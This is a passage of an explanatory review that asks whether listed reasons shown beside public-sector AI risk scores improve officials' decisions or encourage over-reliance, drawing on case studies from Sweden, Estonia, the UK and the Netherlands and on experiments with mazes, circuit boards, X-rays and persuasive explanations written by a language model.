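# Short lists of reasons beside AI risk scores: do they improve officials' judgement or encourage over-reliance?

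## What officials are shown and how reliance is judged

Public authorities increasingly give officials a computer-generated score or recommendation to consult when deciding a person's case. A caseworker may see one before paying a benefit, or a visa officer before granting entry, but the official has the legal authority to decide. Some systems also list a few reasons, usually the three to five factors that contributed most to the score according to the software's calculations. Researchers disagree about whether these reasons help officials notice wrong advice, make them more likely to accept it, or leave their decisions unchanged.

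An invented case will make the question concrete. A man applies for help with his rent, and a caseworker opens his application on a screen that shows this:

- Risk of overpayment: 0.71 (high)
- Recommendation: withhold payment and investigate
- Confidence: moderate
- Main factors: declared income 40% below last year's; change of address in the past 90 days; an earlier claim closed for missing documents

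Besides what is on the screen, the caseworker has the applicant's file, which contains his payslips, his tenancy agreement and a letter from his employer confirming that his hours were cut in March. She has about twenty minutes. She can follow the recommendation with one click, but if she pays the claim despite it, she must type in a reason. The advice and reasons she sees on the screen about this one applicant together make up an explanation packet.

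*Decision support tool „OTT“ for employment counsellors in the Estonian PES* (Leinuste, 2021) shows a jobseeker with a 36% chance of moving into work, labelled "very low", an 18% chance of returning to unemployment, and the main factors behind the assessment. The Estonian counsellors who handle ordinary cases had 220 to 320 clients each and about 20 minutes of counselling per client. An OECD entry, *OTT2* (2026), describes a successor that combines data from public registries in real time. Sweden's Public Employment Service uses a similar tool to help decide who joins Prepare and Match, a programme in which private firms coach jobseekers. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a study of how the agency explains these decisions, reports that caseworkers saw a recommendation and a ranked list of ten factors. That is an unusually long list, and the letters sent to jobseekers named only four.

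How freely an official can depart from the advice depends on the agency's rules, which often make it harder to depart in one direction than the other. Helgesson (2024), in *SPES's Job Seeker Profiling*, told a conference on the agency's behalf that the Swedish caseworker always makes the final decision, except on how much the private firm earns. Yet in 2022 a caseworker needed a committee's approval to put someone into the coaching programme against the recommendation, but only had to record a reason to keep out someone the tool had recommended (Rambjer 2025, *Prediction versus Discretion*). Some caseworkers told interviewers that they hesitated to ask for exceptions because the group in charge rarely granted them.

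*Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, reports that officials using a British Home Office immigration tool must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The report is based on the group's reading of documents it obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The Home Office has told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, that staff can accept or reject each recommendation and that it sets no targets for either. These accounts can both be true, because requiring an explanation only for rejections makes rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it, even without targets. Neither account establishes how many officials are swayed by the extra work.

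Another British department, the Department for Work and Pensions, describes in a December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a model that picks out risky requests for advance payments of a benefit and refers them to an employee. The employee gets no risk rating and does not know that a model made the referral. The department also mixes in requests from a control group, so a referral is only weak evidence that a request is risky. The employee reviews the available information and decides.

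### What the packet contains

The score, recommendation, confidence, reasons and file are different kinds of information, and an official who confuses them will misread the packet.

In the invented case, the score is a probability. The model predicts that about 71 of every 100 applicants with a score like this one's would receive too much money. Scores in real use are not always so easy to interpret. The Swedish score in 2022 was the sum of two predicted probabilities, one for full-time and one for part-time work within six months, and Rambjer warns against treating the total as a probability. Caseworkers could not make this mistake because they saw only the category into which the score fell.

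Somebody has to choose a cutoff to turn a score into a recommendation. If the benefit office withholds payment and investigates above 0.60, an applicant who scores 0.71 is investigated. If it raises the cutoff to 0.75 because it is short of investigators, the same applicant is paid. Sweden made a change of this sort on 8 September 2022. Before that date, the cutoff stayed at 0.2 for a jobseeker's first 250 days out of work; from that date, it began to rise at day 180. Someone 240 days out of work with a score just above 0.2 would have gone from "search independently" to "needs a programme" overnight. A list of personal factors could not explain that, because only the cutoff had changed.

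Confidence describes how reliable a risk score is. Two applicants can both score 0.71 when one resembles thousands of past claimants and the other only a dozen, but the second score deserves less weight. Readers can easily mistake the 0.71 itself for the confidence.

Each listed reason contains two claims, one about the applicant and one about the model. For example, "Declared income 40% below last year's" means that the applicant declared that much less income, which the caseworker can check against the payslips. It also means that this input raised the risk score, which she cannot check from her desk. Either claim can be false while the other is true, and neither amounts to evidence that the applicant is claiming money he should not have.

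She needs the file for that, because it holds information the model never received. The employer's letter gives an innocent explanation for the fall in income, the first factor on the list. The listed reason might prompt her to look for the letter, or it might make looking seem unnecessary, and the wider dispute is about which effect such reasons have. To find out, experimenters show some participants the full packet and others a bare recommendation, meaning the same advice without reasons, and compare their decisions.

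The explanations described so far each concern a single case. An explanation of the whole system covers which data the model uses, how often it is wrong and who set the cutoffs. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* makes a similar distinction between outcome-based explanations, which clarify the result of a particular decision, and process-based ones, which concern how an organisation designed and governs its system. Helgesson's slides give the Swedish model's accuracy as 76% when it sorts people into near to and far from the labour market, against 59% for a chance benchmark. The results for each group are more useful than the overall figure. Of every 71 people whom the model placed far from work, 59 did not find a job; of every 29 whom it placed near, only 17 did. A caseworker who knew these figures would have reason to doubt "near" more than "far", which she could not have learned from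 a list of factors about a single jobseeker. She still could not tell from the figures which of the 29 were mistakes.

Agencies sometimes blur the two kinds. The Swedish letters listed four factors that mattered "in your case", but the template put length of unemployment first for everyone, and only the other three varied with the person.

### Where the short list comes from

The short list of reasons has its best-known legal precedent in American consumer lending. Congress's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* gave every applicant whom a lender refuses a right to a statement of the specific reasons. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rules under that law, a lender must disclose the principal reasons. The rules set no number, but the Bureau advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. If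 the lender used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

The Swedish letters similarly named factors, such as "your city of residence", without giving the factor's value or the direction of its effect. The lending rules bind creditors, not employment offices, so the two are similar only in form, but that form reflects assumptions about who will read it.

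Congress meant the statement of reasons to help refused applicants. The legislative history, reproduced in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, gives two purposes. The requirement should discourage discrimination, because lenders know they must explain their decisions, and teach applicants "where and how their credit status is deficient", for instance that they have changed jobs recently or already owe too much. Those aims have survived considerable regulatory change. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the bureau withdrew its 2022 circular on refusals by complex algorithms in May 2025. The bureau amended the lending rules again in 2026, but none of the three main changes listed in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) concerns the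 statement of reasons.

A refused borrower reads such a list to learn what he can contest or put right. A caseworker reads it before the decision, knowing little about the applicant beyond the file, to judge whether to follow the advice in this case. "Length of residence" may be enough for the borrower, who knows how long he has lived at his address and can object if the lender has it wrong. The caseworker can't tell from it whether the model has weighed that fact sensibly. The advice to stop at about four reasons was also a judgement about what helps applicants, and nobody presented it as a finding about what helps the person deciding.

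### Trust and reliance

Whether reasons help the caseworker is a question about what she does, and the everyday phrase "trusting the computer" is too broad to describe that. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI (XAI), adopts a distinction from the researchers Lee and See between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Here, trust is the caseworker's opinion of the system, and reliance is whether she follows its advice, which an observer can record without asking her.

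Reliance can be good or bad, depending on whether the advice is right. In the rent case, the advice to withhold payment is right if the man would have been overpaid.

| | The official follows the advice | The official rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance: she withholds money that he was not due | Under-reliance: she pays him too much |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance: she withholds rent support that he was due | Appropriate reliance: she pays him what he was due |

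Reliance is appropriate along only one diagonal of the table, so counting how often officials agree with the system cannot measure it. An official who followed every recommendation of a system that was right 76% of the time would never under-rely, but would over-rely in the 24% of cases where it was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to separate the cells. Thirteen measured over-reliance specifically, and eight measured under-reliance. In 20 of the 22, the participants were novices, often crowd workers recruited online, so very little of this evidence comes from people who decide such cases for a living.

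A filled-in table can still mislead, because it counts the caseworker as following the advice even if she had decided to withhold payment before she saw it. Most of the experiments therefore ask participants to decide once alone and again after seeing the advice. One family of measures, which Raees and Papangelis trace to Schemmer and colleagues, uses only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ. It counts how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right at first reject incorrect advice. Swedish caseworkers see the recommendation before they make their assessment, so there is no first decision to compare with it.

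Agencies also have difficulty knowing the right answer, whereas experimenters choose cases whose outcome they know. An employment office can learn whether a jobseeker would have found work without a programme only if it left that person out of one. Its records may also be incomplete. Rambjer reports that when the Swedish agency checked its files by hand, 20 to 25% contained notes of a job or course of study that was missing from the register.

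Trust in a system is justified when it rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the case at hand. A questionnaire cannot detect this. Suppose the staff of two offices all give 6 out of 7 to the statement "I trust the system's advice", but the advice is right nine times in ten in one office and six times in ten in the other. The ratings are identical, so in at least one office they don't match the system's reliability. Adding the accuracy figures would reveal that mismatch, but not whether trust varies from case to case as it should. The caseworker ought to trust the score less for the man with the employer's letter than for an applicant whose file supports the reasons, and one overall rating cannot show whether she does.

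Ratings are also a poor guide to behaviour. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on trust, found several in which what people reported did not match what they did. Some people struggle to put their attitude to a system into words. Raees and Papangelis add that a person may distrust a system but still have to rely on it, or think highly of one merely because it tends to agree with them. A Swedish caseworker who follows the tool's refusal in order to avoid the committee has relied on the tool without necessarily trusting it. Questionnaires are still the right way to measure trust itself, which matters to an agency that wants its staff to use what it has bought. But a finding that reasons raised trust does not show that they improved decisions.

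### Two biases and four views

Psychologists have named two ways a careful person can end up in the wrong cell of the table. Automation bias means using a computer's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. The caseworker sees 0.71, concludes that somebody or something has already checked, and leaves the employer's letter unopened. The ICO's guidance uses the term for over-reliance on AI outputs in general, and calls the opposite fault "automation-distrust bias". The narrower sense is more useful here because over-reliance can have other causes. For example, a caseworker may read every page and still be persuaded by a plausible list of reasons.

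Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept information mainly when it fits what one already believes. If the second of three listed reasons is that the applicant moves house often, a caseworker who already distrusts such people will find it convincing and read no further. A colleague who liked the applicant at interview will dismiss all three reasons, and the score will have changed neither official's view.

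If officials have automation bias, seeing the advice should move their decisions towards it, whatever they thought beforehand. With confirmation bias, officials divide according to their earlier opinions, and the average decision may barely change even though many of them have become more confident. Researchers who don't record those earlier opinions will have trouble telling confirmation bias from no effect.

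There are four competing views on giving a caseworker in this position a list of reasons. One is that the list helps officials catch errors, because they can check each reason against the file. Another is that reasons are persuasive, so officials accept the advice more readily whether or not it is right. A third is that officials follow their own judgement and a short list of reasons changes little. The fourth is that an authority owes reasons for the sake of accountability, whatever their effect on the accuracy of its decisions.

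## The view that listed reasons help officials catch errors

People who expect listed reasons to help argue that a caseworker can check a reason against the file, but not a score such as 0.71. If a listed reason is "change of address in the past 90 days", she can compare it with the date on the tenancy agreement. The list also helps her see where to apply knowledge that the model wasn't given, such as which local employers cut hours in spring and how often her own agency mixes up its records. Given only a recommendation, she must either trust it or redo the whole assessment.

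The third factor on her screen is an earlier claim closed for missing documents. She opens the claim history, which takes a minute, and sees that the claimant's date of birth there is eleven years earlier than this applicant's. The two men share a name, and a clerk attached the other man's claim to the applicant's record, so the model based its score partly on the wrong person's history. She corrects the record and asks for a new score. If the new score is 0.52 and the office's cutoff is 0.60, the recommendation changes and the applicant gets his rent money. If the software cannot rescore a case, she can set the recommendation aside and decide from the payslips and the employer's letter.

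Without the list, the caseworker could have found the same mistake only by going through every record behind the score, and she has twenty minutes. A similar check would expose an outdated record, such as an old address that should have been removed from the system a year ago. It would also expose an irrelevant fact. He may have moved because his landlord sold the building, for example, which has no bearing on whether he declared his income honestly. Registers do come to differ from case files, as the Swedish agency's manual check showed. But a false item appears on the list only if it affects the score enough. If the other man's claim had ranked sixth, the caseworker would never have seen it.

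### When checking is worth the effort

A list of reasons helps a caseworker catch errors only if the caseworker checks it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) treats over-reliance as a choice that people make, often without noticing, by weighing effort against benefit. Verifying the AI's advice, or doing the task alone, makes a right answer more likely but takes effort that accepting the advice does not. People check when a right answer is worth more to them than the effort of checking, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking easier.

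Suppose the caseworker needs fifteen minutes to check a bare recommendation against the file, and the list cuts that to four. She is then more likely to check it. If each reason sends her back through the same payslips and letters, the check still takes fifteen minutes and the list makes her no more likely to do it. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit because reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

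Researchers tested this idea with mazes that had a starting point and four possible exits. Participants had to identify the real exit. A simulated AI suggested an answer and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the route to it drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the drawn route went through a wall. Easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. The researchers recruited 731 people online for five studies and told them nothing about the system's accuracy.

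The table gives the main comparisons. A positive estimate means over-reliance was lower in the second condition than in the first. The estimates are on the statistical model's own scale, not in percentage points. The researchers counted a difference as notable only if its interval excluded zero.

| Comparison | People | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy maze: suggestion alone, then with drawn route | 170 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
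| Medium maze: the same | the same 170 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Hard maze: the same | 170 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Medium maze: written directions, then drawn route | 170 | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Hard maze: the same | 170 | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Hard maze: bonus of 1 cent per right answer, then 50 cents | 114 | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The drawn route made no detectable difference on easy mazes, as the researchers had predicted, because people could find the exit about as quickly as they could follow the line. The researchers had also expected a benefit on medium mazes but did not find one. The route helped only on hard mazes, where following a line until it hits a wall is faster than solving the maze.

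Written directions ("left, up, right") describe the same route, but the reader has to trace them square by square. In an exploratory comparison, people given written directions over-relied on the AI about as much as people given no explanation. This is relevant to officials because a caseworker's list of reasons is also in words, and she has to find the matching page of the file herself.

The researchers then tried to make the errors obvious. They gave 15 new participants hard mazes on which the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none accepted a wrong exit. The group was tiny, and the result depends on software that can detect where its own answer breaks the rules. If a benefits model could do that, it could avoid its mistakes instead of marking them for officials.

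Higher pay for right answers also reduced over-reliance. In the last study, 76 people could give up part of their reward for an explanation. Out of a full reward of 100 credits, they valued a drawn route about 17 credits more on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 credits more than written directions. The sums were trivial, since 100 credits were worth at most ten cents, but the preferences were in the direction that the cost-benefit account predicts.

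A maze favours this view, though, because anyone who has checked the drawn route has also checked the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used "perfect" explanations, and that SHAP, a common method of feature attribution, does not necessarily show whether a prediction is right. In two earlier studies, they had people answer questions about Wikipedia passages with the relevant words highlighted. The effects looked small, so the researchers stopped both studies early and did not publish the figures. They think people could skim even the longer passages without help. They may be right, but looking for the relevant line in a few pages of text is closer to casework than solving a maze is.

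### Circuit boards, X-rays and future events

Better evidence comes from professionals doing tasks close to their own work. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland had 35 minutes to sort 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw a quality score from the software, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map, which coloured any area the software had flagged as a possible defect. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one, again with or without a heat map.

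The first row of the table shows balanced accuracy, the average of how often people were right about the sound cases and how often they were right about the faulty ones.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed right advice | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
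| Overruled wrong advice | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory study, workers with heat maps followed more of the correct advice and rejected more of the wrong advice, which is what defenders of explanations hope for. They took no longer, at about five seconds a board, and nearly three quarters of them did better than the software alone.

The radiologists' overall accuracy also improved, but only because they followed right advice more often. Their rejection of wrong advice fell by seven percentage points, so over-reliance rose while under-reliance fell. Senoner and colleagues attribute the gains in general to people both following good advice and overruling bad advice, but this is true only of the factory. They report no significance test for the radiologists' drop, which may be due to chance. Their accuracy figures for the software imply that it was wrong on just five boards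 and five X-rays, so the bottom row of the table rests on very few images, however many people looked at them.

The researchers also repeated the factory task with online workers who had no experience of circuit boards. The heat map raised these workers' balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the professionals. If the benefit came mainly from experts checking the software against what they know, the amateurs should have gained much less. The map seems more likely to have helped by showing people where to look.

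That makes it harder to apply the result to a list of risk factors. A factory worker can look at the coloured area and see whether a component is missing. A counsellor who reads that a jobseeker is unlikely to find work because he is 58 and has been unemployed for two years can confirm both facts, but she can't check whether he will find a job.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) builds a general theory on this difference. It argues that explanations improve decisions only so far as they let a person verify the answer, and that most explanations instead describe how the model reached it. The paper lists 29 experimental tasks. The explanation allowed verification in five, and those are the only five in which it clearly helped people and software together to beat either one alone. This tally is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves when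 they already knew the results. But the theory fits the results for both the mazes and the circuit boards. The paper also notes that predictions about people have a limit, because even a perfect reading of the case cannot remove chance from what someone does next.

Some official decisions require a prediction, such as whether a man will reoffend, while others are mostly about the present, such as whether he has declared his income correctly. A caseworker may be able to check his income against his payslips. A list of reasons that directs her to them works rather like a heat map, so the evidence from Siemens is more relevant to her than to a judge reading a reoffending score.

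In *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* (2025), Zocholl, Stampouli and two colleagues at the Innovation Lab of Europol, the European Union's police agency, give explanations qualified support. They concede that no known method guarantees a full account of how a model works. They also warn that a convincing explanation can encourage automation bias, and that one which matches an officer's expectations can feed confirmation bias. They still think that doing without explanations is the larger risk, because AI suggestions already influence decisions whether or not anybody explains them. They offer no measurements to support this judgement.

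Zocholl and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a hand holding a banana, which a model had classified as a handgun. The heat map highlights the finger that appears to pull a trigger, and anyone who sees it can understand the mistake. They argue that explanations are most valuable for false alarms of this sort. An explanation is of great use to an innocent person stopped by mistake, but of little use to a fugitive whom a camera system correctly identifies. This applies only partly to the officer, who does not know beforehand which alarms are false and so has to read every explanation to benefit from the few that expose a mistake.

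### Checking a fact and checking its weight

In the invented case, the caseworker caught the error because one of the three inputs was false. Suppose instead that the claimant's income did fall by 40%, he did move, and the closed claim was his own. The caseworker would have confirmed everything on the list and might feel that she had confirmed the advice. But she could not tell whether a 40% fall in income should have raised the score a little, a lot or not at all, because that depends on the outcomes of thousands of past claims she has never seen.

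The Dutch probation service had a failure of this kind when faults in its risk tool, OXREC, went unnoticed for years. OXREC uses characteristics such as age, sex and drug misuse to estimate the chance that a person will reoffend within two years, and staff were using it about 43,500 times a year. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security reports that the service's software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners since its introduction in 2018. The software also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 in the general reoffending formula, instead of the 0.571 in the published model. The inspectors simulated these and other faults and estimated that about 21% of general reoffending scores fell into the wrong risk category, usually one that was too low.

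OXREC's score could be wrong even when every fact about a person was correct, because one factor had been given a faulty weight. The tool did not show staff which factors had contributed most, but a list would hardly have exposed this error. A probation worker who saw "drug misuse" on the list would have found it in the file and agreed that it applied.

Even the facts were harder to check than they seemed, because the tool's developers and the Dutch probation service defined eleven of the thirteen characteristics differently. The developers counted people as working if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas the service also counted volunteers and people looking after their children. A probation worker could therefore confirm that a man was "in work" by the service's definition when he was not by the model's. The software also treated everyone as free of severe mental illness.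 A short list cannot reveal this omission, because it leaves out both the factors the model ignores and those that ranked too low to appear.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that once a person has seen a model's answer, an ordinary explanation adds no information about whether that answer is right, unless the person brings some knowledge of the subject. This is because ordinary explanations are derived from the model alone. The paper gives the example of an alien who knows no human language. If the model sorts an article under sport and highlights the word "basketball", the alien learns that the model connects that string of letters with sport, but cannot judge whether it should.

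Defenders can reply that caseworkers have background knowledge, and Chen and colleagues describe how a knowledgeable reader can use it. She can judge whether a factor is relevant, and object if a reoffending score depends on race. She can also judge whether its effect runs in a sensible direction, and object if more education makes a defendant look more dangerous. Officials can therefore check some weights as well as facts. An official can often recognise a weight that should be zero or that has the wrong sign, provided the packet shows the direction of the effect, but she is very unlikely to notice a weight of 0.512 in place of 0.571.

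An official's sense of what is relevant can also mislead her. Chen and colleagues discuss a model that detects fake hotel reviews and treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. They first present the word as a factor that people would rightly reject as irrelevant, but later explain that it may be a good clue, because the fake reviews were of Chicago hotels and people inventing a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. A reader who rejected the model's advice on seeing "Chicago" would have rejected some correct answers.

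Fok and Weld call a related problem "right for the wrong reason". After the caseworker strikes out the other man's claim, the applicant may still have under-declared his income. She has shown only that one reason was false, so she still has to work through the file to find out whether he should be paid.

The defenders' best argument is that a list can be useful even if it doesn't verify the advice. Fok and Weld accept that partial help can be enough if it makes checking much easier, and that a list of factors will sometimes reveal a fatal flaw, as when a lung cancer model bases its diagnosis on a mark outside the lung. They expect such cases to be rare. A defender can agree and still argue that reading three lines takes seconds, while a tenant may lose his home because of a wrong refusal. The Dutch inspectors also regarded the missing information as a defect, because staff needed to know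 which factors had driven an estimate in order to put it in context. But the list is worth including only if it does no harm in the many cases where it reveals no flaw, and in some experiments people who saw reasons accepted more of the wrong advice.

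## The view that listed reasons persuade whether or not the advice is right

Software that lists reasons does so for every recommendation, so when a model misjudges an applicant, the packet still shows the factors that raised his score, in the same format as for a correct score. Critics of these lists conclude that they mostly work as arguments for the recommendation, and that officials who read them will accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong.

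Suppose the caseworker in the rent case never opens the claim history. An experienced investigator might have picked the three facts on her screen, and together they suggest someone with something to hide. If she had seen only the score of 0.71, she might have checked the payslips because she had no other information.

Defenders of these lists expect them to make officials follow wrong advice less often, so only experiments that report results for right and wrong advice separately can settle the matter.

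### How a list could persuade

People may treat the mere presence of reasons as a sign that a system is competent. A colleague who can explain a judgement usually knows the subject better than one who can't, and it is natural to judge software the same way. In June 2026, *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, reported an experiment in which 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, first without help and again after seeing an AI's advice. About half also saw the main factors behind the advice, calculated with SHAP. The researchers tampered with the model's input data so that its advice was wrong half the time.

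Participants who found the AI's reasoning clearer also rated the AI as more competent, and those who rated it as more competent more often gave up a right answer for wrong advice. Participants who held the AI responsible for the outcome also did this more often. Matschak and colleagues think that people who hold the AI responsible feel less need to justify the decision themselves, and so check it less carefully. For officials, holding the AI responsible may matter more than seeing it as competent, because officials have to answer for their decisions.

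These results are weaker than they appear. The researchers randomised only the explanations. They measured trust and responsibility by questionnaire, and people who like computers may both give high marks on every scale and follow the advice. The plain correlation between seeing the reasons and switching to wrong advice was 0.105, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people. In one path of the statistical model, people who found the AI clearer switched to wrong advice less often than others who gave it similar marks for competence and responsibility.

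A plausible explanation can also stop people from looking for evidence. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people who received long written explanations tended to believe the plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants who trusted the AI more followed its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If reasons raise trust, they could reduce checking, unless they also make checking much easier. But the correlations do not establish that an explanation made anyone stop checking the evidence.

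Critics also worry about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one saw first. A caseworker who reads "declared income 40% below last year's" before she opens the file may dismiss the employer's letter as an excuse, though she might have believed it if she had read it first. The evidence that listed reasons have this effect is thin. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, describe a review that begins with praise and ends with criticism, and suggest that a reader could stop at the highlighted first sentence and miss the ending. They did not test whether the position of the highlights mattered.

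### Empty reasons

The strongest version of the critics' view is that almost any reason will persuade people. It goes back to a 1978 experiment in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues approached 120 people at a library copying machine and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, that the person asking was in a rush, or an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which researchers call "placebic", after placebo. When the person asking had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without a reason, 94% with the real reason and 93% with the empty one.

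Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people to use a diet app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group of ten saw no explanations. A second group saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third saw real ones, which described the calculation and how certain the system was.

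Nobody in the first group chose the salad, while four people did in each of the other two. The groups with empty and real explanations also gave similar trust ratings, which were mostly higher than those from the group with no explanation. However, each group had only ten people, all with a background in IT. The supposedly empty explanation also included a promise that the recommended meal would give users the best result. All four people who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise. The salad was also not clearly a mistake, because the mother had said she would put up with it if avoiding it meant losing too much progress.

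Later findings are mixed. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, cite an earlier experiment in which even explanations with random content made people follow advice more often. In their own pilot study, 121 people decided whether to lend money to twelve applicants, and the AI was wrong about four of them. People who saw the profit or loss the AI expected from each choice followed its advice more often than people who saw no explanation or a list of how much each factor counted, especially when the AI was wrong. If any reason were enough, the list should have persuaded people as often as the forecast did.

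Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, found the opposite effect. They asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its answer. People given these explanations were less likely to follow the AI than people given none. Most participants favoured their own first choice, perhaps because people have firm opinions about pop songs.

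Enthusiasts for the placebic effect tend to leave out a limit in Langer's experiment. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that people accepted uninformative excuses for small inconveniences, and that Langer's team proposed they consider a reason's content carefully only when something prompts them to. It is hard to say whether casework falls within that limit. Withholding a man's rent money is serious, and a conscientious official will want a proper reason for it. But the caseworker can accept the recommendation with one click and must type an explanation to reject it, so from her point of view agreeing is a small inconvenience.

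### Bansal's reviews and Jabbour's X-rays

Bansal and colleagues measured over-reliance directly, with 1,626 people recruited online. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the American law school admission test. In many earlier studies, the AI had been far more accurate than the people it advised, so anyone could improve by copying it. Bansal's team chose cases on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions, compared with 85 to 87% and 67% for people working alone in the pilot studies.

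Every group that received advice saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer. For the law questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for whichever option the AI had picked. These arguments had the same tone and length for wrong options as for right ones.

The AI's advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations made no measurable further difference. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words behind the answer. On the beer reviews and the law questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out in the average.

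For the book reviews, however, the explanation improved people's accuracy by 5% on the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes about books were obvious to people, who learned after each review whether they had answered correctly and may have come to rely on the AI less. The paper's summary, that explanations raised acceptance of advice regardless of its correctness, therefore holds for two of its three tasks. The exception suggests that an explanation is less persuasive when the reader can easily see that the answer is wrong.

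*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test with professionals. The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states between April 2022 and January 2023. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely three possible causes were. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of those six, the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model rated anyone aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

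A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray the model had used. For the pneumonia model, some of these areas were outside the lungs and showed signs of age, such as low bone density, so anyone who understood the map had good reason to discard the prediction.

| | Change from the 73.0% that clinicians scored without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
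| Standard model, with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, with heat map | −9.1 points |

Biased predictions did a great deal of harm, and the heat maps did not reliably reduce it. The difference of 2.3 points between the last two rows has an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have helped somewhat, made matters slightly worse or done nothing. The experiment does not show that explanations cause over-reliance, though people often cite it as evidence that they do. Clinicians followed the biased model with or without a map, and the estimate slightly favours the map. The result is stronger evidence against the hope that professionals will notice a flaw when an explanation displays it. Jabbour said afterwards that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself. A line reading "age: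 84" would have shown the role of age more plainly than a heat map over a collarbone, so written reasons may work better than this result suggests.

Later medical research has not supported that hope. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and adding a heat map produced no further significant gain.

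### Reasons written by language models

Language models can turn a list of factors into fluent prose, and critics expect fluent prose to persuade more than a list. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (May 2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this on 320 people recruited online. Half predicted whether American adults earned above a certain income, and half predicted whether secondary school pupils would pass a class. Everybody saw a table of facts about each person and a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. One group saw nothing else. The other three groups also read an explanation that GPT-4o had been told to write neutrally, somewhat persuasively or extremely persuasively. The model's predictions were right about 67 to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the instructions.

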